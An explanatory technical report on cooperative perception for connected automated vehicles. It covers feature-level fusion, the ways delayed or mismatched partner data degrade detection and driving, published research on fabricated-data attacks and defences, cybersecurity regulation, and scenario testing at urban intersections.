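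Now suppose the vehicle uses a partner's data to speed up. It normally passes a parked van at 30 km/h, but drives at 50 km/h when a roadside unit reports nobody behind the van. If the unit has missed a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead, the vehicle would have stopped in time from 30 km/h. From 50 km/h, with half a second's delay and hard braking, it hits her at 44 km/h. If the unit misses one pedestrian in 100, that miss may be fatal when the vehicle speeds up on the unit's reports, but leaves a vehicle that only slows down on them no worse off than it would be without them.

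The two uses therefore need different evidence. To justify slowing down, a maker has to show that false alarms are rare enough and the braking is gentle enough. To justify speeding up, it has to know how often the partner's detector misses people in that place, and the collective perception message contains no tested figure for this.

### Use on public roads

In Europe, Volkswagen has sold cars with V2X radio since introducing the eighth-generation Golf in 2019. These cars send position messages and hazard warnings, not lists of detected objects. The collective perception standard followed in 2023, and its interoperability tests took place in November 2024. In the United States, SAE published a comparable sensor-sharing standard, J3224, in 2022, and the Federal Communications Commission adopted final rules for the newer V2X radio technology in 2024. China, which has its own message formats,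 chose 20 cities and groups of cities in 2024 for pilot projects that link vehicles with roadside equipment and cloud services. These steps make shared object lists possible, but they don't show how many vehicles act on them.

Hasan and colleagues (2026) say that external hazard data have not been widely integrated into the safety-critical functions of automated driving because the data may be uncertain, late or incomplete. This is a general judgement rather than a survey finding, so it doesn't rule out small services that depend on such data. The parking service at Stuttgart airport depends on outside sensors, but the building's own system monitors the route, and the car does not have to interpret a list of objects from an unknown sender.

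## Fusing neural-network features from several vehicles: a simulation study

An object list leaves out whatever the sender's detector failed to recognise. Intermediate fusion may recover some of these objects, because partners send neural-network features instead of finished detections. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, tested whether this helps a vehicle drive. They ran six cooperative detectors on simulated recordings, one with early fusion, one with late fusion and four with intermediate fusion. They then connected four of the six detectors to driving software in CARLA, an open-source simulator, and drove the same routes with good data, delayed data and errors in the partner's reported position.

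### How V2X-ViT works

One of the intermediate-fusion models was V2X-ViT, which Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2022) designed for cars and roadside units with lidar. Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching the parked van and a roadside unit has a view behind the van.

The first step is encoding. The ego vehicle sends its position and heading, and the roadside unit uses them to convert its own lidar points into the ego vehicle's coordinates. An encoder network then sorts the points into columns 40 centimetres wide and computes a feature map, a grid seen from above with a list of numbers, called channels, for each cell. The unit compresses the map by a factor of 32 and sends it to the ego vehicle, which expands it.

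By then the ego vehicle has moved 1.4 metres, if it is travelling at 50 km/h and the data are 100 milliseconds old. It therefore shifts and rotates the received map to match its current position. This alignment is only as accurate as the reported positions, and it does not correct for the pedestrian's movement. The model also receives the age of each map, so that it can learn during training to allow for movement.

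The third step, attention, combines the maps. For each grid cell, the model calculates a score s for every source, including the ego vehicle itself. The score depends on the features in that cell and on whether the sender and receiver are vehicles or roadside units. The scores become weights:

weight of source j = exp(s_j) / (sum of exp(s) over all sources)

The fused features are the weighted sum of the sources' features. If the model scores the ego vehicle 0 and the roadside unit 2 in a cell behind the van, their weights are 12% and 88%. The model learns this scoring in training, and Xu and colleagues found that it gave the roadside unit more weight where the cars' view was blocked. Another kind of attention compares each cell with its neighbours in windows of three sizes, which helps when a partner's features are slightly misaligned.

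The last step is decoding. Two small network layers turn the fused map into boxes, each with a position, size, heading and confidence score.

The weights in a cell add up to 1, so giving a partner's features more weight leaves less for the ego vehicle's own. Old or misplaced features from a partner can weaken the evidence for a pedestrian whom the ego vehicle detects clearly. This risk is lower with late fusion, because the ego vehicle's own box stays on the list unless the software discards it as a duplicate.

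Xu and colleagues tested the model with position errors of typically 0.2 metres, heading errors of 0.2 degrees and a delay of 100 milliseconds. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. V2X-ViT fell from 0.71 with perfect data to 0.61. Late fusion fell from 0.62 to 0.31 and early fusion from 0.71 to 0.38, both below the 0.40 that the ego vehicle achieved alone. On this evidence, V2X-ViT looked like the safest choice for imperfect links.

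### Features from a differently trained partner

All of this assumes that the partner's encoder and the ego vehicle's fusion layers are compatible. An object list gives speed in metres per second, but no standard defines what each channel of a feature map represents. The layers that produce a channel and the layers that use it adjust to each other during training, so another company's network may use the same channel for something else and detect pedestrians just as well.

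*Bridging the Domain Gap for Multi-Agent Perception* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares the feature maps of two lidar detectors for the same scene. Where there were objects, one map had low values and the other had high values. The grids and the number of channels also differed. When the researchers gave V2X-ViT features from partners with a different version of its usual encoder, its average precision fell from 0.71 to 0.27. With another type of encoder it was 0.35. The ego vehicle scored 0.40 alone, so the partners' features made its detection worse. Late fusion still scored above 0.50 in both cases. Training an extra network to translate the partners' features raised the two scores to 0.58 and 0.73, but this required examples from similar encoders.

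Networks can be mismatched even when they share an architecture and training data. *HyDRA* (Song, Kang and Ahn, 2026) tested partners that matched the ego vehicle in both but came from a separate training run. On real recordings, with one compatible partner and two of these, feature fusion scored 0.42 at the loosest matching threshold, while late fusion and the ego vehicle alone each scored 0.50. For pedestrians, feature fusion scored 0.25 and the ego vehicle alone 0.33. The separately trained network had also learned to detect objects without cooperating, so the experiment does not show whether this or the separate training run caused the mismatch.

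Evidence that two vehicles can safely share features therefore applies to one pair of software versions.

### Six error patterns

Guo and colleagues ran the ego vehicle's own detector and the cooperative detector on the same scenes and compared both with the true positions. They judged whether a detection was correct by the same 50% overlap rule that SMIRK's developers used. They then sorted the cooperative detector's errors by type and by whether the ego vehicle's own detector had been right.

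| Error after cooperation | Ego vehicle was right alone ("misleading") | Ego vehicle was wrong alone ("miscorrected") |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | It detected a pedestrian, and fusion lost her | It missed her, and fusion missed her too |
| Wrong position | It placed her correctly, and fusion moved her | It missed or misplaced her, and fusion reported her in the wrong place |
| Object that does not exist | It reported nothing there, and fusion added a false object | It reported a false object, and fusion kept it |

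Only misleading errors make the vehicle's perception worse than it would have been alone. A miscorrected error is a missed chance to improve it, but may still be a partial improvement, since reporting a pedestrian a metre from her true position is better than not reporting her.

On the recordings, with perfect links and lidar on every car, V2X-ViT reached an average precision of 0.96, with 0.2 misleading and 0.9 miscorrected errors per frame. With cameras only, its precision was 0.60, and misleading errors rose to 1.3 and miscorrected errors to 6.0 per frame. When cars with lidar cooperated with cars that had cameras, some models did better than a lidar car alone and others did not. Differences between partners' sensors can therefore cancel the benefit of cooperation even when the links are perfect.

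### Driving with good and bad data

For the driving tests, Guo and colleagues started with 32 routes in one simulated town. They kept only those the driving software completed without a violation when it received perfect perception data, so they could attribute later failures to perception. A new roadside unit appeared every five seconds, 12 metres ahead of the vehicle, on the right. In the delay test, the unit's data were 0.5 to 1 second old. In the position test, its reported position was wrong by up to 0.6 metres along each axis and its heading by up to 0.6 degrees.

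The driving score works like Bench2Drive's, but counts only the part of the route completed before the first violation. Each table cell gives the average score out of 100 and the share of routes with a collision.

| Perception | Good data | Delay | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle alone | 69.1, 36.8% | unaffected | unaffected |
| Early fusion | 77.1, 26.3% | 72.9, 31.6% | 64.2, 42.1% |
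| Late fusion | 78.9, 26.3% | 71.2, 36.8% | 74.3, 31.6% |
| F-Cooper (intermediate) | 75.9, 31.6% | 71.2, 31.6% | 62.5, 42.1% |
| V2X-ViT (intermediate) | 81.0, 26.3% | 65.1, 42.1% | 77.2, 26.3% |

With good data, all four systems drove better than the ego vehicle alone, and V2X-ViT did best. V2X-ViT also handled position errors best, but with delayed data it did worst and scored below driving alone. Early fusion and F-Cooper scored below driving alone with position errors. Late fusion was the only method that scored above driving alone in both tests, although with delayed data it collided on as many routes as the ego vehicle did alone.

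The error counts suggest why. On routes that V2X-ViT completed without a violation, miscorrected errors averaged 94 with good data and 99 with delay, so the vehicle's existing weaknesses hardly changed, but misleading errors rose from 18 to 43. Most of the additional errors were detections of objects that did not exist, probably because an old feature map shows a moving car where it used to be. On routes that ended in a violation, delay raised from 3 to 22 the number of times early fusion lost an object that the ego vehicle had detected. For late fusion this number never exceeded 0.3, as expected if the ego vehicle's own boxes are kept.

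Guo and colleagues describe two collisions. In the first, the ego vehicle slowed down for a car approaching a junction from far away when the data were good. When the data were delayed, the system missed the car, as did the ego vehicle's own detector, and the vehicles collided. In the second, position errors made the system misplace a partly hidden pedestrian, and the vehicle hit her. The researchers classify this as a misleading error, which by their definition means that the ego vehicle's own detector had placed her correctly.

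These results partly contradict the original tests of V2X-ViT, in which it still outperformed the ego vehicle alone with a delay of 400 milliseconds, while late fusion fell behind at 100. The longer delays in the driving tests may explain some of the difference. Another reason is that the original tests required boxes to overlap by 70%. If the box for a car 4.5 metres long is 1 metre too far forward, the overlap is only (4.5 − 1) / (4.5 + 1) = 64%, so the detection counts as wrong, but a planner would probably still brake for that car. Similarly, *CoVLM-Bench* (2026) reports that better cooperative perception did not necessarily improve planning in the MDrive benchmark.

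### How much 19 routes can show

The collision rates are all multiples of 1/19: 26.3% is 5 routes out of 19, 31.6% is 6, 36.8% is 7 and 42.1% is 8. Guo and colleagues mention 32 routes in their conclusion, but these rates imply that 19 were left after filtering. V2X-ViT therefore had collisions on two fewer routes than driving alone when the data were good, and on one more when the data were delayed.

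V2X-ViT collided on 5 routes without delay and 8 with it. Suppose exactly three routes had different outcomes, all worse with delay. If delay had no effect and each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way with probability 2 × 0.5³ = 25%. Six routes would have to change in the same direction to bring the probability below 5%.

The driving scores are a little more informative. With 19 routes, one route can change the average by at most 100 / 19 = 5.3 points, so V2X-ViT's fall from 81.0 to 65.1 must come from at least three routes. All four systems also scored lower with delay and with position errors than with good data. But the 4-point difference between V2X-ViT with delay and the ego vehicle alone could come from a single route, as could late fusion's 2.1-point lead. The study gives fairly good evidence that bad data reduce the benefit of cooperation,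 but much weaker evidence about which methods perform worse than no cooperation.

The researchers also tested which types of error were associated with violations. In the condition with position errors, each additional misleading position error was associated with 17% higher odds of a violation (p = 0.014). However, they tested six error types in each condition, and a standard correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.05 / 6 ≈ 0.008, which none of their results meets.

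The design also affects the comparison in several ways:

- The ego vehicle collided on more than a third of the routes when it drove alone, even though perfect perception would have prevented this. Cooperation has much more room to help such a vehicle than a robotaxi with several kinds of sensor.
- A roadside unit was always close by, and its network was compatible with the ego vehicle's. On real roads most places have no such unit.
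- The delays were five to ten times the 100 milliseconds that is typical of moderate traffic.
- The intermediate-fusion models had done better with other cars as partners than with roadside units in the tests on recordings, but the driving tests used only roadside units.

*CoSel* (2026) shows that a larger test on the same simulation platform is possible. It uses 85 combinations of route and scenario, compares methods on identical routes and gives 95% confidence intervals for the differences, although it runs each method only once. More routes would not remove the dependence on staged hazards, and *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (2026) criticises simulator studies for their thin traffic and narrow range of encounters. In the real-vehicle tests in *CooperDrive* (2026), vehicles that shared object-level results anticipated hazards earlier without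 changes to their planners. This supports late fusion but does not address the risks of sharing features.

### Errors that matter to the ego vehicle

Average precision treats a car reported one metre too close and a car reported one metre too far away as equally wrong. For a vehicle approaching that car from behind, the second error is more dangerous, because its planner will overestimate the room it has to brake. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, rescored cooperative detectors to account for this difference, using real recordings from an intersection near Munich with sensors on a vehicle and beside the road.

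Their measure weights each part of an object by (distance to the object's centre / distance to that part)², with distances measured from the ego vehicle. For a car whose centre is 10 metres ahead, the rear end at 8 metres gets a weight of 1.56 and the front end at 12 metres gets 0.69. A box that misses the near end therefore scores lower than one that misses the far end. The table compares the cooperative models with vehicle-only versions on a scale from 0 to 100.

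| Sensors | Ordinary score, alone | Ordinary score, cooperative | Safety-weighted score, alone | Safety-weighted score, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 28.6 | 54.1 | 31.0 | 43.3 |
| Lidar | 57.0 | 67.5 | 55.1 | 55.8 |
| Both | 61.9 | 71.1 | 60.9 | 68.4 |

The cooperative model still scored higher in every row, but with lidar its lead fell from 10.5 points to 0.7. Liao and colleagues attribute this to boxes that the model placed slightly farther from the ego vehicle than the real objects, possibly because the roadside sensors view the objects from another direction. Some of these may be what Guo and colleagues call misleading position errors, and they occurred without any artificial delay or position error.

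The rescoring leaves out objects that were completely hidden from the ego vehicle, such as a pedestrian behind a van, which is the case where cooperation should help most. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of the total benefit, but a good test of whether cooperation makes the vehicle worse at perceiving objects it can detect itself.

Liao and colleagues also estimate that cooperation could reduce collisions at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. They assume that each point gained on the safety-weighted score prevents 0.37 collisions a year. The models with both sensors gain 7.5 points, which gives the reduction of 2.8. The lidar models gain 0.7 points, which would give a reduction of only about 0.25. No collision data support this proportion, and the researchers call their assumptions strong.

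### "No worse than alone" as a requirement

High accuracy with good links does not show that cooperation never makes a vehicle's perception worse. Guo and colleagues conclude that cooperative perception "should not perform worse than ego vehicle perception". That sounds like a requirement a safety case could use, but its meaning depends on what a manufacturer compares.

The easiest comparison is between average scores. *ViCo3D* (2026) defines "collaborative gain" as the fused score minus the score of the ego vehicle alone. Suppose the ego vehicle alone detects 800 of 1,000 pedestrians, and cooperation finds 50 more but loses 5 of the original 800. The system detects 45 more pedestrians overall, so it passes this comparison. But if one of the 5 is in front of the car, the car may hit someone it would have avoided without cooperation. Averages over routes have the same weakness. V2X-ViT's 5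 collisions against 7 could mean that it avoided two of the seven, or that it avoided four and caused two new ones.

A stricter version applies to each object and requires that cooperation never remove an object the ego vehicle has correctly detected, or move it farther away. This rules out the most dangerous misleading errors. The rule cannot sensibly forbid false objects in the same way, because the ego vehicle cannot confirm an object that a partner reports behind a van. Instead, there needs to be a limit on how often false objects occur.

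A vehicle that meets the stricter version can still be unsafe. In the simulation, a vehicle could have done no worse than it would alone and still collided on 7 of the 19 routes. The requirement also compares perception rather than driving, so the baseline has to be the vehicle at the speed it would have chosen without the partner's data.

Proving the requirement by testing takes many encounters. By the formula applied to Waymo's mileage, showing that cooperation spoils fewer than one correct detection in 10,000 would take 30,000 independent encounters without a failure, for every combination of software versions that may share features. Even if cooperation had caused no additional collisions on the 19 routes, the true rate could still have been as high as 15%. *General Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) points out that researchers rarely document the conditions in which cooperation makes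 things worse, so published research is also a poor guide to how often this happens.

### Checking the requirement while driving

A maker can supplement tests with a check in the vehicle. The ego vehicle can run its own detector on its own features alongside the fused one, which takes some additional computing. Every object that its own detector reports must also appear in the fused result, in about the same place and no farther from the vehicle. If it doesn't, the planner uses the ego vehicle's own detection. The check doesn't require the true positions, and it would probably have caught the misplaced pedestrian in the simulation.

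The drawback is that the vehicle also keeps its own false detections. Liao and colleagues show a scene in which cooperation removed several of these. To get this benefit, a manufacturer must let fusion overrule the ego vehicle's detector in some cases, and then show that fusion does not discard correct detections of people.

Song and colleagues propose a check for incompatible features. The partner sends both its features and its finished detections. The ego vehicle decodes the features with its own network, compares the resulting boxes with the partner's detections, and switches to late fusion for that partner if they disagree. The comparison score averaged about 0.5 for compatible partners and 0.01 or less for incompatible ones. With at least ten objects to compare, the check misclassified fewer than 2.5% of partners from a single frame. With only one object, it rejected 42% of compatible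 partners, which loses some benefit but is safe. The check takes 9.4 milliseconds per partner per frame.

Song and colleagues say that their score does not guarantee that fusion will help. If the partner's detector misses a pedestrian, both lists may omit her and therefore agree. The check also depends on the partner being honest. In *PEARL*, Maleki and Radha (2026) instead have the ego vehicle store several feature translators and pick the best match for each new partner in 1.67 milliseconds. They warn that a badly matched translator can make the result worse than the ego vehicle's own, so a maker would still need the comparison with the ego vehicle's detector.

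To handle delay, the vehicle can limit the age of the data it uses. *Scalable Edge-assisted Fusion and Path Prediction for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) measures the greatest age at which emergency braking still stops a car before it enters another vehicle's path. The limit depends on the situation. Suppose a partner detects a stationary obstacle when the ego vehicle is 20 metres from it. With the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier examples, the ego vehicle needs 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h, so the data can be 1.3 seconds old. From 40 km/h it needs 14 metres, and the limit is 0.5 seconds. From 50 km/h it needs 21 metres and cannot stop in time even with fresh data. In this example, the delays Guo and colleagues tested would be acceptable at 30 km/h but not at 40.

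*Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) proposes turning cooperation on only when it is likely to help, based on how much of the road ahead is hidden, how confident the ego vehicle's detector is and how good the connection is. It notes that designing such a trigger remains an open problem. Detector confidence is a weak signal in the most important case, a completely hidden pedestrian, because the detector produces no detection and so no low score.

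Any of these checks may lead the vehicle to drop a partner's data, which can itself be dangerous. If the roadside unit has reported a pedestrian behind the van and its data then become too old, a vehicle that returns to its own perception loses track of her. It should keep her on its map and slow down until its own sensors can clearly see where she was.

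## False data from a trusted sender

Mismatched features and late messages cause accidental errors, but a dishonest partner can choose its errors. It can report a car that does not exist, or leave out a pedestrian, where and when this does the most harm.

### What a digital signature proves

A device that sends V2X messages in Europe holds a certificate from an authority that has checked its right to take part. The certificate contains a public key, and the device keeps the matching private key secret. The device uses the private key to calculate a signature from the exact contents of each message, and the receiver checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature proves that the message came from a device holding that private key and that not a single bit has changed since it was signed.

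A digital signature does not prove that a message's contents are true. An attacker who controls a car's software can delete a pedestrian from its list of detected objects before the car signs the list. The signature is still valid, so receivers accept the list. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, give this as the reason that V2X security standards cannot block such attacks. Secure hardware could protect the car's perception software, but they consider it difficult to deploy and vulnerable to attack.

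### Inventing and hiding cars

Their study, presented at USENIX Security 2024, became a common reference for later work. It assumes that the attacker controls one participating car, including its sensors and software, but cannot break the cryptography or change what other cars send, and that some nearby cars are honest. The attacker tries to make one victim detect a nonexistent object at a chosen place, or miss a real one, while the rest of the scene stays accurate. For intermediate fusion, the study also assumes that the attacker knows the victim's neural network, which is realistic where partners share one network because each has a copy.

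The researchers ran 300 simulated scenes for each aim, with three to five cars sharing lidar data and the target within 30 metres of the victim. The last column of the table shows how often their own defence detected the attack.

| Type of fusion | Attacker's aim | Attack succeeded | Defence detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Invent a car | 86.0% | 83.8% |
| Early | Hide a car | 87.3% | 81.2% |
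| Intermediate | Invent a car | 90.0% | 83.4% |
| Intermediate | Hide a car | 99.3% | 83.6% |
| Late | Invent a car | 98.7% | 80.8% |
| Late | Hide a car | 0.3% | not reported |

The test for an invented car was lenient because it counted any detection that overlapped the target area as a success. Late fusion looks almost immune to attacks that hide an object, as long as an honest vehicle sees the object, since the attacker cannot delete it from that vehicle's list. But if only the attacker's car can see behind a parked van, the attacker can leave out a pedestrian there, and the omission will look normal.

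The researchers also recorded eight scenes with three real cars at Mcity, a University of Michigan test site, and ran the attacks on the recordings with Baidu's Apollo driving software. In one scene, the victim was turning right at a green light. With early fusion, the attacker made a false car appear in 76% of the frames over five seconds, on a path that crossed the victim's, and Apollo stopped to let it pass. With intermediate fusion, a false obstacle appeared directly in front of the victim in 92% of the frames. In another scene, the victim was pulling out of a parking space while the attacker hid a car approaching from behind. With early fusion, the hidden car reappeared only in the last five frames, and Apollo reported a collision in the replay.

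### Comparing maps of free space

Under the proposed defence, each car uses its own lidar to divide the road around it into free, occupied and unknown areas, and broadcasts the result as a map of about 10 kilobytes. A receiver raises an alarm if the fused data show a car where an honest map shows free road, or show nothing where a map shows an object. The attacker can also send a false map that matches its false data, and the detection rates in the table already account for this.

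The paper's summary gives a detection rate of 91.5% with 3% false alarms, but its detailed results show detection rates between 81% and 84%. For pedestrians, the false alarm rate rises to about 14%, because a person takes up so little space that ordinary errors in the maps look similar. On the Mcity recordings, the defence raised the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. In that time, a car that brakes hard after a half-second delay can stop from about 25 km/h.

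The method works only if at least one honest car can see the place in question. In the simulated scenes, the honest cars' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. Coverage would be much lower if the victim's only partner were the car sending false data, because the victim would have only its own view.

### Other ways to test a partner

A receiver can also run its fusion network with and without a partner's data and treat a large difference as suspicious. But an honest partner that reveals a hidden pedestrian also changes the output, so the receiver has to tolerate some difference, and false data about one object may stay within that tolerance. The computation also grows with the number of partners, and *CP-uniGuard* (2025) criticises methods that check partners one by one as inefficient.

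Consensus methods avoid some of this work. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes ROBOSAC, which draws random groups of partners and compares each group's result with the ego vehicle's own detections until it finds a group that agrees. One false object among many hardly changes the overall agreement, so the attacker often stays in the group. Voting among the cars can fail because attackers outnumber honest cars, or because an attacker sends the false data only to its victim, which leaves the others with nothing to contradict.

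The ego vehicle's own sensors are the only source that a dishonest partner cannot edit. Zhang and colleagues' defence detected 70% to 78% of false objects, including ordinary detection errors, when it used only the ego vehicle's map, and 80% to 85% when it also used the other cars' maps. But the ego vehicle cannot check anything outside its view.

Trust scores instead use each partner's history. The ego vehicle records how often a partner's reports have agreed with other evidence and gives less weight to partners with poor records. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify a weakness in this method in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*. If a partner reports 20 objects at a time and one is always false, its reports are 95% correct whether the ego vehicle has watched it for one second or ten minutes, so watching for longer does not help.

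Their own defence, SABER, keeps a separate score for each object that a partner reports, and the partner's worst score limits how much the ego vehicle trusts that partner. They tested it against the 2023 intermediate-fusion attack, with one object faked or hidden for ten frames, about a second. They compared it with ROBOSAC, with a trust-score method called MATE, and with LUCIA, which gives less weight to partners whose features differ from the rest.

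| Defence | Hidden car: liars flagged | Hidden car: honest partners flagged | Invented car: liars flagged | Invented car: honest partners flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | 3.9% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| LUCIA | 30.0% | 27.7% | 27.1% | 27.4% |
| MATE | 94.7% | 26.0% | 34.3% | 20.7% |
| SABER | 85.9% | 1.3% | 87.6% | 1.4% |

ROBOSAC and LUCIA did no better than guessing, flagging honest partners about as often as those that sent false data. MATE flagged most of the partners that hid a car, but also a quarter of the honest ones. SABER did much better, and it also worked on object lists, where it flagged 90% of the partners that hid a car and all of those that reported a car that wasn't there.

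An attacker who knows how SABER works may still be able to evade it. Liu and colleagues say that it may miss attacks of one or two frames, and that an attacker who switches between objects spreads the evidence over several scores. On object lists, its detection of invented cars rose sharply only when an attack lasted ten frames rather than seven. A partner car also loses its bad record whenever it changes its identifier.

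Several attackers can also back up each other's false data. *GLST* (2026) reports that LUCIA worked well against one attacker but much less well against two. With two attackers, LUCIA's average trust score was 0.68 for honest partners and 0.62 for attackers, and the two groups' scores overlapped heavily.

### Reports that nobody else can check

All of these methods need a second view of the same place. A partner helps the ego vehicle most by reporting areas the ego vehicle cannot see, where it has no view of its own to compare with the partner's data. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this "verification asymmetry" in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*. In a staged example from *CATS* (2025), a vehicle blocks the ego vehicle's view at a junction and sends false data about the hidden area, describing a car running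 a red light.

Lin and colleagues study attackers who send false data only about areas the victim can't check. In their main simulated data set, ROBOSAC and a second consistency check accepted such an attacker in more than 97% of cases, and the victim's average precision fell from 0.91 to 0.61. Unlike earlier versions, this attack did not require knowledge of the victim's network, but it did rely on data that the other cars were sharing. When the attacker had only its own observations, the second check accepted it in 37% of cases.

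Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, doubt that such attacks are very dangerous, because blind spots tend to be far away. In the example they examine, the nearest false object is more than 20 metres from the victim. Their argument is reasonable for cars hidden behind other cars several lanes away, but much weaker for a pedestrian behind a parked van, who may be 8 metres ahead.

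Lin and colleagues also propose a defence, STTrust, which checks whether a partner's objects suddenly appear, vanish or jump, and builds a trust record from the results. It rejected 95% to 100% of attackers but accepted only about 70% of honest partners. Without the trust record, it accepted about 95% of honest partners but rejected only 39% to 80% of attackers. The attacks in this test were designed to pass checks that look at a single moment, so the results are little evidence of how well STTrust would detect an attacker who invents a car that moves smoothly.

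On recordings from real roads, STTrust restored all of the accuracy that the attacks had removed, but a defence that rejected every partner would have done the same. Those recordings contain only two cars, so rejecting the attacker leaves the ego vehicle alone, and it scored 0.55 alone, slightly above its 0.53 with an honest partner.

### Small lies in plain view

Being able to see an object does not fully protect the ego vehicle either. In the 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues shifted the reported positions of real cars by up to half a metre per frame. A shift that small looks like ordinary measurement error, but over several frames the ego vehicle's tracking software began to follow the false path, and its prediction software extended that path into the ego vehicle's lane.

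In simulated traffic recordings, an attacker with full knowledge of the prediction software made another car's predicted path come within 3 metres of the victim in 25% to 46% of scenes. In recordings of real traffic, it did so in 5 of 45 scenes (11%). When the simulated victim was allowed to react, a car in the next lane that seemed to drift over caused needless braking in 9 of 12 runs and cut the victim's speed by about half within a second. In 4 of 10 other runs, the victim braked late for a stopped car that was partly in its lane.

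The existing defences detected fewer than 13% of these attacks. Free-space maps, which had detected more than 80% of invented cars in 2023, detected only 5% to 13% of the shifted ones, because a shifted car's false position still overlapped its real one. A new defence, PoseGuard, compares partners' features only around objects that could affect the vehicle's path. At a 5% false alarm rate, it detected 58% to 84% of the attacks in simulated traffic and about half in real traffic.

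PoseGuard mainly detects how strongly the attacker pushes its version of the scene. In single-frame tests, a gentler form of the attack still moved the detected car close to the intended place in 42% to 68% of cases, and PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15% of those attempts. An attacker who knew about PoseGuard could therefore choose the gentler form and accept that it would fail more often. The researchers themselves call PoseGuard "not an assured cure".

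### The cost of suspicion

Most partners will send honest data most of the time, so a defence also has to be judged by how it performs when there is no attack. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (2026) reports that two trust filters lowered average precision by 13 to 21 points out of 100 when there was no attacker, mainly by suppressing useful data. Corrupting one partner's features lowered it by 0.7 points, so in this test the filters did at least 18 times as much harm as the corruption. However, the corruption was not designed to fool the detector, and a deliberate attack could do far more damage.

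Attackers can also use a defence to discredit honest vehicles. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes an attack in which an object in the scene makes an honest car's data disagree with the others', so the defence rates that car as less trustworthy. The paper proposes that each car run the same check on its own data and mark any suspicious area as uncertain, so that receivers ignore its data for that area. This protects the car's reputation, but the other cars lose its view of that area.

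### What cybersecurity rules require

In countries that apply the UN regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, a vehicle needs approval under it before sale. The version of *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) in the Official Journal of the European Union requires the manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system and to assess the risks of each vehicle type, including its interactions with external systems. The regulation lists threats that the assessment must cover, and the authority must refuse approval if any is left out.

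Four entries on the list are relevant here: impersonation of another sender, a single attacker posing as many vehicles, accepting information from an "unreliable or untrusted source", and malicious V2X messages from vehicles or infrastructure. Signatures and certificates help against the first two. The list does not limit malicious messages to senders without a valid certificate, so it also covers false content from a valid sender.

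The regulation does not specify how well a vehicle must detect such content. It requires "proportionate" protection, and the authority tests a sample of the measures the manufacturer has documented. A manufacturer could justify weaker protection for a vehicle that only slows down in response to partners' reports than for one that also speeds up. Manufacturers must also report at least once a year on the attacks they have found, but this will not include false data that no vehicle detects. The regulation does not apply to roadside units.

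Regulators' discussions have also focused on the sender's identity. GlobalAutoRegs records a January 2023 meeting at which an expert from SAE International said that cryptographic authentication may be a good answer to false satellite and V2X signals, but that he did not want the regulation to name it before it was widely used in production vehicles. Even universal authentication would not stop a sender with a valid certificate from deliberately transmitting false data.

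ISO/SAE 21434 is the industry standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Its requirements closely match those of the UN regulation, according to guidance from the British approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency (*Cyber Security and Software Updating*). The standard specifies how companies should organise and document their security work, but it doesn't set a detection rate for false messages either.

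ETSI's specification for misbehaviour reporting deals with valid senders more directly. A vehicle that notices suspicious messages can report them to a central authority, which can investigate and have the sender excluded. Exclusion can stop a liar from continuing, but it comes too late for the first victim and depends on somebody noticing the lie. The authority also has to be careful with the reports, because honest vehicles can be flagged too. SABER flagged between 0.6% and 1.5% of honest partners on object lists before any attack had begun. If it flagged 1%, and one partner in 10,000 were a liar, about 100 honest vehicles would be reported for every dishonest one.

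## Testing connected perception at urban intersections

If a vehicle acts on messages from a roadside unit, its maker needs evidence about how the vehicle, the unit and the radio link work together. SUNRISE, a European research project that ended in 2025, developed a framework for producing this evidence. The framework has five parts, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database: scenarios, test environments, a safety argument, monitoring after release, and audits. A vehicle approval authority has tried the framework, according to Connected Automated Driving's *SUNRISE Safety Assurance Framework Handbook* (2025).

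In *Safety Validation of Connected Autonomous Driving Systems in Urban Intersections* (2026), the French research institute VEDECOM applied the parts that concern testing to a Renault Zoe prototype at urban intersections. The car operates at SAE level 4 and has no perception sensors. It has satellite positioning and a stored map, but receives information about traffic lights and other vehicles only from roadside messages, so its ODD includes only intersections with full radio coverage.

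### Choosing scenarios

Test scenarios can come from experts or from recorded traffic. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how SUNRISE lets testers search several scenario databases at once. VEDECOM's researchers wrote five scenarios themselves.

| Scenario | What happens | Values the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | The light turns amber, then red, as the car approaches | Speed 5–50 km/h; 0 to 70 m before the stop line, or 3 m past it |
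| Return to green | The light turns green while the car is braking | Speed at that moment, 0–40 km/h |
| Late light message | The message about the red light arrives late | Delay, 0–2 seconds |
| Car with priority | A car appears late from the right at 30 km/h | Speed 10–50 km/h; distance 10 or 25 m |
| Car without priority | A waiting car suddenly pulls out | Speed 10–50 km/h; distance 5, 10 or 25 m |

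The last four scenarios give 36 combinations of values. None of the five scenarios is about a pedestrian or a cyclist. None includes a lost message or a vehicle that the roadside equipment fails to detect, although these are the most obvious dangers for a car without sensors.

### Assigning tests to the simulator or the track

VEDECOM ran the combinations in a simulator that used the same driving software as the real car. The researchers then took one case from each scenario to a test track, where the real Zoe drove while a traffic simulator followed its position and generated the other vehicles. The simulator sent data about these vehicles to an intersection manager, which forwarded it to the Zoe through a real roadside unit. The Zoe therefore braked for simulated cars, and the team could stage a collision without risk.

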